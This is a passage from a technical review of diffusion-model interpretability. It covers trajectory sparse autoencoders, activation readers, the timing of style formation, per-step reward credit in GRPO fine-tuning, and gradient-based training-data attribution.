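Tinaz and colleagues think early edits must be so strong because information leaks around them. A U-Net's skip connections carry activations straight from its downsampling half to its upsampling half, bypassing the middle block. Information can also bypass the edit through the unprompted run used for guidance. An edit can therefore fail even if the picture isn't settled, because the original information still reaches the output by another route.

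### One feature for a whole trajectory

Yeung and colleagues recorded the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of 50 steps, about ten steps apart. Simply copying the previous recorded activation explains 57% of the variance in the next one, and a fitted linear prediction explains 67%. An SAE trained on the six raw activations would therefore use many of its features to describe content that stays the same. To prevent this, they subtract the linear prediction and keep the residual:

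$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,5$$

Here $a_i$ is the normalised activation at recorded step $i$, counting from 0. The matrix $W_i$ and the vector $b_i$ come from a regression on 50,000 generated images, with a separate fit for each of the block's 64 image positions. The SAE's input is the first activation and the five residuals, $[a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5]$, each rescaled to a similar size. The SAE encodes them all in a single list of feature strengths, called a code, in which about 50 of 3,840 features are active.

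Suppose grass appears at the third recorded step and stays in the picture. The raw activations then represent it at four of the six steps, while the residuals represent it mainly in $r_2$, since the linear prediction accounts for most of the grass signal at later steps. A feature for grass can therefore consist of a single piece at that transition.

If $u_{f,0}, \dots, u_{f,5}$ are the pieces of feature $f$, its direction in the activations at each step is

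$$\phi_{f,0} = u_{f,0}, \qquad \phi_{f,i} = W_i\,\phi_{f,i-1} + u_{f,i}$$

The temporal profile shows when the feature adds something that the linear prediction doesn't explain:

$$\rho_{f,i} = \frac{g_{f,i}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} g_{f,j}^2}}$$

where $g_{f,i}$ is the size of piece $u_{f,i}$ on the scale of the SAE's input. A feature that acts equally at all five transitions has a profile of 1 throughout. One that acts at a single transition has $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ there and 0 elsewhere. For 64% of the features, at least three fifths of the squared profile fell on one transition. Without the residuals, this was true of only 4%.

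Yeung and colleagues illustrate three features. The first acts early in denoising and responds to women as the main subject, the second acts midway and responds to house fronts with lawns or driveways, and the third acts late and responds to necklaces on display busts. Not every feature is this clear. Of eight late features that passed the selection rule, only the necklace feature had top images that all showed the same object.

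$W_i$ describes a correlation between activations, not a causal response, although the formula for $\phi_{f,i}$ resembles the chain rule for a trajectory, with $W_i$ in place of a Jacobian and $u_{f,i}$ in place of a direct effect. If the word "cat" adds the same vector to the activations at every step, the regression can predict that vector from the previous step and remove it from the residual, even though the prompt supplied it again at each step. Conversely, if a cat shape in the latent makes the network draw whiskers later, the whiskers may appear in the residual even though they are a carried effect. A temporal profile therefore shows when something new appears in the activations, which can differ from when the prompt contributed it.

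### Recovering the time of a prompt switch

Yeung and colleagues tested the method on changes whose timing they knew. They generated one image with the original prompt and another from the same noise with a switch partway through, such as from "cat" to "tiger". For each feature, they calculated the change in strength $\Delta h_f$ between the two codes, averaged over the edited object. They then took the set $S$ of the five features that changed most and added up their profiles:

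$$E_i = \sum_{f \in S} |\Delta h_f|\,\rho_{f,i}$$

The estimated time of the switch is the first transition at which $E_i$ reaches half its maximum. In a simplified case with three features, two change by 3 and 2 and act only at transition 2, while the third changes by 1 and acts only at transition 4. Then $E_2 = 5 \times 2.24 = 11.2$, $E_4 = 2.24$ and the other values are zero, so the estimate is transition 2.

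They used 290 pairs of prompts and switched prompts after 9, 19, 29 or 39 steps, which gave 1,160 cases. The estimate was correct in 60% of them, compared with 25% by chance. The version without residuals was correct in only 25%, because it chose the first transition almost every time. As a check, they also used the new prompt from the beginning, and the method chose the first transition, the earliest answer available, for 260 of 290 images.

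The 60% figure depends on how one chooses the features. In the analysis that Yeung and colleagues had specified in advance, a trained classifier chose and weighted the five features, and the highest-scoring transition was correct in only 36% of cases, though this was still better than the 25% without residuals.

They also trained classifiers to identify when the switch occurred directly from the change in the code. The table compares four dictionaries with similar numbers of active features. Yeung and colleagues trained the table's per-step dictionaries themselves, on residuals.

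| Dictionary | Same feature at every step | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories, with residuals | Yes | 45% | 40% |
| Whole trajectories, without residuals | Yes | 31% | 33% |
| One dictionary shared by all steps | Yes | 35% | 32% |
| One dictionary per step | No | 63% | 42% |

The per-step dictionaries have an advantage here because each of their features belongs to one step, so the features that changed show when the switch happened. But they can't follow a feature from one step to the next. With only five features, their lead over the trajectory dictionary is too small to be reliable.

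Earlier switches also change the activations more, so a classifier could estimate when a switch happened from the size of the change alone. When Yeung and colleagues scaled all changes to the same size to rule this out, accuracy rose to 54% with residuals and fell to 27% without them. This is better evidence that the residual features contain information about timing.

The latest switches hardly affected the image. Even at the 90th percentile across images, the visible difference in the edited region fell from 0.63 for the earliest switch to 0.04 for the latest. Yet the method estimated the time of the latest switches more accurately than chance. At the step where the prompt changes, both runs still have the same latent, so any difference between their activations there is a direct effect of the prompt. The network evidently continues to respond to the prompt after 39 of 50 steps, when the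 response can no longer change the image much.

For a second test, they used DiT-XL/2, which takes an ImageNet class label instead of a prompt. In each of 1,500 cases, they switched the label at one of three steps, so chance accuracy was 33%. Using five features, they identified the step in 62% of cases with the trajectory dictionary and 54% with a dictionary conditioned on the noise level, like TIDE's. Using all features, they identified it in 80% and 51%. The trajectory dictionary's advantage with five features disappeared when they removed the size of the change. Size alone was enough to identify the step in 90% of cases with the TIDE-style dictionary and about 85% with the trajectory dictionary, so this test is a weaker check on whether individual features indicate timing.

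Yeung and colleagues say it is still unclear what the features mean and what causal role they play. Five features could indicate when an edit occurred but were no better than chance at identifying what kind of edit it was. When the researchers used the features to steer images, the trajectory dictionary did about as well as most other designs. This shows that its directions can affect generation, but not that the features act at the times given by their profiles. One could test those times by suppressing a feature only around its peak, then only at other steps, and comparing the finished images.

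### Asking questions about the activations

A dictionary limits a researcher to the features it contains. Yamamoto and colleagues instead trained readers that can answer questions in ordinary language. They trained one reader for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step run, using about 2.5 million questions and answers about 500,000 generated images. Some questions are about details the prompt specifies, and others are about details it leaves open, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt specifies only "capital letter a".

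The table gives the accuracy at step 6 on 3,000 questions of each kind, with another language model as the judge.

| Source of the answer | Detail in the prompt | Detail left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with activations | 55% | 67% |
| Reader without activations | 12% | 36% |
| Reader with another image's activations | 22% | 38% |
| Vision-language model shown the clean-image estimate | 24% | 44% |

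The activations at this step therefore contain much more information about the final image than a vision-language model can detect in the current estimate. This agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' result for object locations, although step 6 is not the very beginning of denoising and the two studies used different models.

Accuracy on details specified in the prompt stayed about the same at later steps, while accuracy on details the prompt left open improved. Between steps 6 and 21, accuracy improved little for questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint, and much more for questions about textures, colours, clothing and the exact kind of object. Accuracy on colour and material improved mainly between steps 6 and 13, and accuracy on the number of objects improved mainly between steps 13 and 21.

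A correct answer shows that the activations contain the information, provided that the reader couldn't have guessed the answer. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a wrong answer could mean either that the information is missing or that the reader can't extract it.

### What is readable may not be decided

An image can still be changed after researchers are able to predict it from the activations. Tinaz and colleagues could roughly predict an object's location at the first step, yet with early edits they could still move it to another quarter of the picture in 80% of attempts. The prediction described where the object would go without those edits.

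With a deterministic sampler, a sufficiently good probe could in principle predict the whole image from the starting noise and the prompt, before the network runs. The step at which a detail becomes readable therefore depends partly on the probe. The network also receives the prompt at every step, so its activations can contain the word "cat" late in generation even if the word no longer affects the image.

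Conversely, some colours may have become hard to change before Yamamoto and colleagues' readers could identify them. In Sammani and colleagues' prompt-switching experiments, colour was among the first things to become fixed, but the readers improved substantially on colour after step 6. This comparison is loose because the questions also covered small details such as the colour of a hat, which may settle later than the colour of a table.

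Only an intervention can establish what is decided at a given step, and the answer depends on the kind of intervention. A strong edit to the activations may change the output when a new prompt does not. The evidence on style may be an example.

### The disagreement over style

Tinaz and colleagues could change the style only in the middle of the run. But when Sammani and colleagues switched prompts, style was among the first concepts to become fixed. The suppression test by Mazur and colleagues described earlier worked only in the early steps, but it removed an object (a cat) rather than a style, so it doesn't show when style forms.

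The failure of the early style edits is fairly easy to reconcile with the results of the prompt switches. Tinaz and colleagues stopped adding the style feature after the early stage, and the network continued with an ordinary prompt, which may have undone the change. Sammani and colleagues kept the style in the prompt until the end, so a prompt switched early also applied to the middle and final steps. Perhaps style has to be introduced early and also reinforced in later steps.

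The success of the middle edits is harder to explain. Adding a feature may be more forceful than changing a prompt, because the edit adds a chosen direction at every position, with a strength that the researcher sets. It may therefore override a latent that a new prompt could not. If so, the network can still change the style at the middle steps, but the failed prompt switches suggest that a new prompt alone is usually not enough to make it do so.

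The choice of features may also have favoured the middle stage. Tinaz and colleagues selected the three style features by inspecting the middle step's dictionary, then looked for features with similar labels at the other steps. Those labels are names of objects, so the matched features may not represent the same style. However, they saw features active across the whole picture at every step they studied, including the first, and thought these might represent style or setting.

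A single feature may not be enough. When Lei and Yao tried to remove styles such as ukiyo-e and watercolour from SDXL, suppressing 50 features per block instead of 10 generally weakened the style but didn't remove it. Style seems to be spread over many features for colour, light, texture and contour.

The two studies also measured success differently. Tinaz and colleagues counted even a slight rise in CLIP similarity as success, whereas Sammani and colleagues required a judge to recognise the style in the finished image. Some edits at the middle timesteps may have added a cartoon-like texture without turning the picture into a cartoon. One of the three "styles", sea and sand, is closer to a subject.

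Differences between the models are a less likely explanation. Sammani and colleagues didn't test Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they found the same early timing for style in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, which are also U-Nets. Different definitions of "early" could account for part of the disagreement. Tinaz and colleagues' middle stage begins after 40% of the run, so a style that is settled shortly after that point would be early compared with accessories but would fall in their middle stage.

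In a steering experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues trained small additions to the network's weights until the reader at step 6 gave the desired answer, such as "watercolour". With the tightest limit on how much the image could change, 84% of the images then looked like watercolours. This suggests that activations at step 6 already contain usable information about style. However, the added weights were active at all 28 steps, so the experiment can't establish which steps produced the watercolour style.

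A direct test would compare prompt changes with feature edits in the same model, using the same starting noise, stages and judge. In one set of runs, the prompt would name the style only during the early, middle or final stage. In another, the researcher would add style features during the same stages, choosing the features separately at each step by their effect on finished images. Each edit should change the network's output at that step as much as the style prompt does.

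If the features still worked in the middle stage and the prompt didn't, the kind of intervention would explain the disagreement. If neither worked there, the original edits were probably too strong or the original measure too lenient. If both worked there, the disagreement would more likely come from the model, the judge or the boundary between the stages. Naming the style in the prompt from each step in turn until the end, as Sammani and colleagues did, would then show whether the early lock-in also occurs in this model.

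## Dividing a final result among the steps

A feature's history shows when something appears in the network, but not how much each step added to the picture. Another approach divides a number that describes the result, such as how well the picture matches the prompt, among the steps. Researchers have mostly done this to train image generators or to find influential training images, and only occasionally to explain a prompt's effect.

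### Crediting each step with a gain in reward

Developers often fine-tune image models with reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of images for one prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the steps behind the better images more likely. Flow-GRPO, a common method, gives every denoising step behind an image the same credit, based only on the finished image. If one step gives a couch the wrong colour and a later step corrects it, both get the same credit.

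Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, and Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, credit each step separately. After every step, they complete the image from the current latent with a deterministic sampler and score the result. If $R_k$ is the score after step $k$, the step's credit is its gain, $g_k = R_k - R_{k-1}$. Here is an invented example with four steps:

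| Latent | Score of the completed image | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 0.40 | |
| After step 1 | 0.62 | +0.22 |
| After step 2 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| After step 3 | 0.74 | +0.19 |
| After step 4 | 0.78 | +0.04 |

The gains sum to 0.38, the final score minus the starting score. This holds for any scores because the intermediate scores cancel, as they do when we swap the prompt one step at a time.

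Real scores fall as well as rise. Savani and colleagues show two runs for one prompt that both ended at about 0.90, although their scores had dropped at different steps. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) also found frequent oscillations, and argues that a step affects the gains of later steps. Savani and colleagues tried giving each step part of the credit for later gains, but training worked better when each step was credited only with its own gain.

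Savani and colleagues measured the average size of the gain at each step for 256 prompts, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten steps and PickScore, a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. The gains were largest at the first steps and shrank towards the end. They conclude that early decisions about composition produce most of the improvement. However, this average ignores whether a gain is positive or negative, so a step that often spoils the image counts as much as one that often improves it.

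The gains are also poorly suited to attribution because each one mainly measures the effect of the fresh random noise added at that step. Both methods add this noise at every step because reinforcement learning needs varied images. If we removed it and completed each image with all the remaining steps, the latents before and after a step would lead to the same picture, and every gain would be zero. In the example, the starting score of 0.40 already includes everything the prompt would do in a run without fresh noise, and the gains don't divide that part among the steps.

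The pattern over time may also partly reflect the sampler, because Flow-GRPO's noise formula adds more noise at early steps than at late ones. Deng and colleagues found that with the usual noise setting, nearly every sample had a negative gain at the ninth of ten steps. They took this as a sign of too much noise at that step and adjusted the noise separately for each step.

By training on the gains, Deng and colleagues raised the average PickScore of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 21.72 to 24.64, while Flow-GRPO reached 23.31. The noise adjustment accounts for part of the difference, but training on the gains beat Flow-GRPO even without it. When they trained for GenEval instead, the score rose to 0.97, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 3.83. The model had apparently learned to increase its reward partly by sacrificing image quality.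 Savani and colleagues' method learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four of their settings and ended with a higher reward in three. After training on PickScore with guidance on, their model scored 0.71 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO and 0.63 before training.

Credits can be useful for training even if they don't divide the final result correctly. Deng and colleagues also tried crediting each step with $R_k$ itself, which counts every earlier gain again, and this still beat Flow-GRPO. *DeFlowCritic* (2026) similarly credits each step with a score rather than a gain, using a critic that scores partly denoised latents without decoding them into pictures.

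### Different rewards, different steps

The division also depends on what the reward measures. Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, studied seven rewards on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They took good images from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5, added noise to them, and had the smaller model denoise each noisy version 16 times. With a lot of noise, little of the original survives and the results are no better than the model's usual pictures. With less noise, more survives and the average score rises. If $m_k$ is the average score from the noise level after step $k$, the credit for that step is

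$$\Delta D_k = \log m_k - \log m_{k-1}$$

An increase from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a credit of $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. These credits also sum to the total change unless some estimates are negative, because Chen and colleagues set those to zero.

For GenEval, lettering accuracy, and ImageReward (a model of human preference), most of the credit went to the early, noisy steps. For the other four rewards, including PickScore and a score for visual appeal, the credit was nearly even across steps. None of the seven peaked late, although Chen and colleagues had expected rewards for fine detail to do so. The early peak for lettering is surprising if letters count as fine detail, but it agrees with the experiment by Staniszewski and colleagues in which a delay of only two steps made new words on simple signs less accurate in Stable Diffusion 3.

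Savani and colleagues found that gains in PickScore were concentrated in the first steps, while Chen and colleagues, who used the same model and also ten steps, found nearly equal credit at every step. The results are compatible because one measures the effect of fresh noise during sampling and the other measures how much of a good image survives at each noise level. Neither can therefore be treated as the only measure of a step's contribution to PickScore.

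Chen and colleagues then trained with four rewards at once and gave each reward more weight at the steps where it had more credit. They kept each reward's total weight across steps unchanged and made the total weight the same at every step. When lettering was one of the rewards, the combined score rose from 2.867 with constant weights to 2.920, and the new weights did better in 11 of 15 matched comparisons. The gain is modest, about as large as its variation between random seeds. When GenEval replaced lettering, the two methods tied at 2.88. Four judges not involved in training preferred the new weights on average in both settings, so varying the weights by step probably helps somewhat.

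### Adding up the influence of training images

Data attribution asks which training images led a model to produce a given picture. One method for classifiers, TracIn, adds up the effects of individual training updates. Whenever the model trains on an image $z$, its weights move in the direction that reduces the loss on $z$. The resulting change in the loss on another picture $z'$ is roughly proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, extended this to diffusion models by averaging over the noise levels used in training, of which there are often 1,000:

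$$I(z, z') = \sum_{\text{checkpoints}} \eta \,\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla L_t(z')\Big) \cdot \nabla L_{t_z}(z)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L_t$ is the denoising loss at noise level $t$, and $t_z$ is the noise level sampled when training on $z$.

A dot product is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a long gradient can dominate the sum even when the two point in fairly unrelated directions. Suppose the training image's gradient has length 1 at both noise levels. At high noise, the generated picture's gradient has length 10 and its cosine with the training gradient is 0.1, so the dot product is 1.0. At low noise, the length is 1 and the cosine is 0.8, so the dot product is 0.8. High noise therefore gets 56% of the credit despite the poor match.

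Xie and colleagues found this kind of imbalance. In a model trained on 10,000 paintings, gradients were longest at noise levels near pure noise. A training image sampled at one of these levels could seem influential for almost any picture. To test this, they took 500 images with scores near zero and recalculated their influence at the noise level where each had its longest gradient. On average, the images moved 4,287 places in the ranking by size of influence.

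Their correction, Diffusion-ReTrac, divides every gradient by its length before adding them. In the example, the contributions become 0.1 and 0.8, and high noise gets 11% of the credit. They tested both versions on a model trained on 5,000 photographs of airplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. This test has a known answer, since the zeros should have little influence on an airplane. The original version often listed zeros among the strongest influences, and the corrected version mostly didn't. In a model of faces, the correction raised the share of distinct images in the top-ten lists for 16 pictures from 31% to 96%, though more varied lists aren't necessarily more accurate.

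*Concept-TRAK* (2025) also scales the gradient at each noise level to length 1. This prevents any level from dominating, but the scaled scores no longer reflect real differences in how much training at each level changes the model.

### Training images at one step of a trajectory

These sums use copies of the finished picture with noise added, so they cover noise levels rather than the steps of an actual generation. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, instead used the latents that generation passed through. For each latent, they considered all the images that could result from continuing with fresh noise. For one picture of a horse from a small model, the share of continuations containing a horse rose rapidly as the noise level fell from 650 to 500 out of 1,000, so they assigned the horse to that interval.

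They then scored the training images separately for each step. Around the time the horse appeared, the images with the most positive influence began to show horses. Once the horse was almost certain, the images with the most negative influence showed horses too. By then the training images could no longer prevent a horse, and the negative ones may have been pushing the picture away from details that were still undecided, such as its colour. Some training images had a positive influence at early steps and a negative one later, which a single summed score would hide.

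In one test, Georgiev and colleagues removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest scores at level 400, retrained the model, and used the new version only between levels 400 and 300. This changed the resulting images more than removing the most similar-looking training images did. The scores therefore identify images that matter in that interval. Georgiev and colleagues left attribution of the full process to future work.

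More recent papers differ on which noise levels are most informative. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a stronger signal at low noise and much less accurate scores at levels of 600 and above. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) found that gradients at a single level, 751, gave nearly the same ranking as an average over several levels. The two papers use different methods and data, so both results may be right. Both also concern the noise levels at which training images are easiest to rank, and those images may have had their effect at other levels.

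*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines a training image's influence as how much the network's output would change, averaged over different noise levels, if that image were removed. It also uses noised copies of the finished picture.

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* compares the network's activations at each selected step for two prompts that differ in one respect, such as colour, given the same noisy latent. It keeps these differences as an ordered sequence, rather than reducing them to one number, and looks for training images with a similar sequence. The researchers tested this on a model that had seen blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but never a red triangle. They then looked at the ten training images ranked highest for a red triangle. When they asked about shape, 92% had the right shape, and when they asked about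 colour, 94% had the right colour. The sequence preserves when each difference occurs, but because each comparison holds the latent fixed, it captures only the prompt's direct effect at each step, not its effect through changes to the latent.

### Dividing a step among the words of the prompt

For prompt words, the most exact division so far comes from work on diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and gradually replace them with words. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* applies integrated gradients at a chosen layer and step. The method moves the activations in a straight line from their values with the prompt masked to their values with the prompt present. Each position's score is the average gradient along this line multiplied by the change in activation.

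Ordinary derivatives can be zero even when the steps affect the result. In the earlier two-step model where naming the concept at either step is enough, both derivatives are zero at the full prompt. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging derivatives along a line. It gives each step one half, and the shares sum to the actual change of 1. It also gives each step one half when both steps are necessary, so, like the Shapley value, it doesn't show how the steps interact.

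In the language model, the scores satisfy

$$\sum_i s_i = F_t(X_t, C) - F_t(X_t, \varnothing)$$

where $F_t$ measures how strongly the model favours a chosen piece of text at step $t$, $X_t$ is the text so far, and $C$ is the prompt. The sum covers all positions, including those of the generated text, so in deeper layers some of the prompt's effect may be credited to words the model wrote.

Both terms on the right contain the same $X_t$, so the scores divide only the prompt's direct effect at that step. If the model has already written "the kitten chased its", it may continue with "tail" even when the prompt is masked. Summing the scores over all steps would still leave out the prompt's effect carried through $X_t$.

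The sum would also mix different quantities. By default, $F_t$ covers only the words that the model has chosen so far, so it is zero until the model chooses its first word. In one task, 22.3% of the steps, most of them early, had no attribution for this reason. The prompt may still have influenced those steps. Using a fixed target sentence avoids the problem, and the paper does this for logic puzzles. In those puzzles, support from the relevant facts was most concentrated at early steps.

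*GRAF-VLA* (2026) sums attribution over all denoising steps for robot controllers that generate movements by denoising. It cuts the link between each step and the previous one so that a single backward pass gives the whole sum, but this also removes the effect that each step carries into later ones.

As in ordinary language models, discrete words make the steps easier to join than an image latent does, because a researcher can use a word such as "kitten" as the target of a new attribution at the step where it appeared. But ordinary gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of a word, whereas a deterministic image sampler is smooth enough to differentiate from end to end.

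Integrated gradients could therefore divide a prompt's effect among the steps for images. As in the earlier calculation with derivatives, each step would have its own copy $c_k$ of the prompt's vectors, but a researcher would move all the copies together from a neutral prompt $c'$ to the full prompt $c$. If $V$ is the score of the finished image, then

$$V(c) - V(c') = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \int_0^1 (c-c') \cdot \frac{\partial V}{\partial c_k}\big(c' + r\,(c-c')\big)\,dr$$

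Each term is one step's share, including the effects that later steps carry forward. The language-model experiments approximated their integrals with 12 points. Doing the same for a four-step image model would mean generating 12 images and backpropagating through each run. But the prompts between $c'$ and $c$ wouldn't correspond to any real text, and the network might respond to them unpredictably.

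### Scale, predicted images and unnamed causes

Anyone who adds up per-step scores has to decide whether differences in scale between steps are real. Savani and colleagues scaled the gains from all steps together, which keeps the early ones larger, and found that scaling each step separately slowed training. Deng and colleagues scaled each step separately and still got good results. Xie and colleagues considered large gradients mostly a distortion. These choices are harmless for training a model or ranking images, but they change the share each step gets. After either kind of scaling, the gains generally no longer sum to the change in the final score.

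Scores for intermediate latents also depend on a predicted image. Georgiev and colleagues used the network's one-step estimate of the clean image and suggested that a better substitute could improve their method. When Deng and colleagues computed rewards from the one-step estimate, their method did worse than giving every step equal credit, probably because reward models are trained on finished images. Completing each image with all the remaining steps fixed this but increased the compute for 20 training updates from 11 GPU-hours to 19. Savani and colleagues used five steps per completion as a compromise, so some of their early gains may come from inaccurate predictions.

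Even an accurate measurement of a step's gain doesn't show what caused it. In the four-step example, the third step's +0.19 could come from the fresh noise, the word "cat", or a response to a shape that the second step drew. To isolate the word's effect, a researcher could repeat the third step without it, keeping the latent and the fresh noise the same, and then complete both images with the full prompt. An attribution graph of the whole network could in principle trace the difference to particular features.
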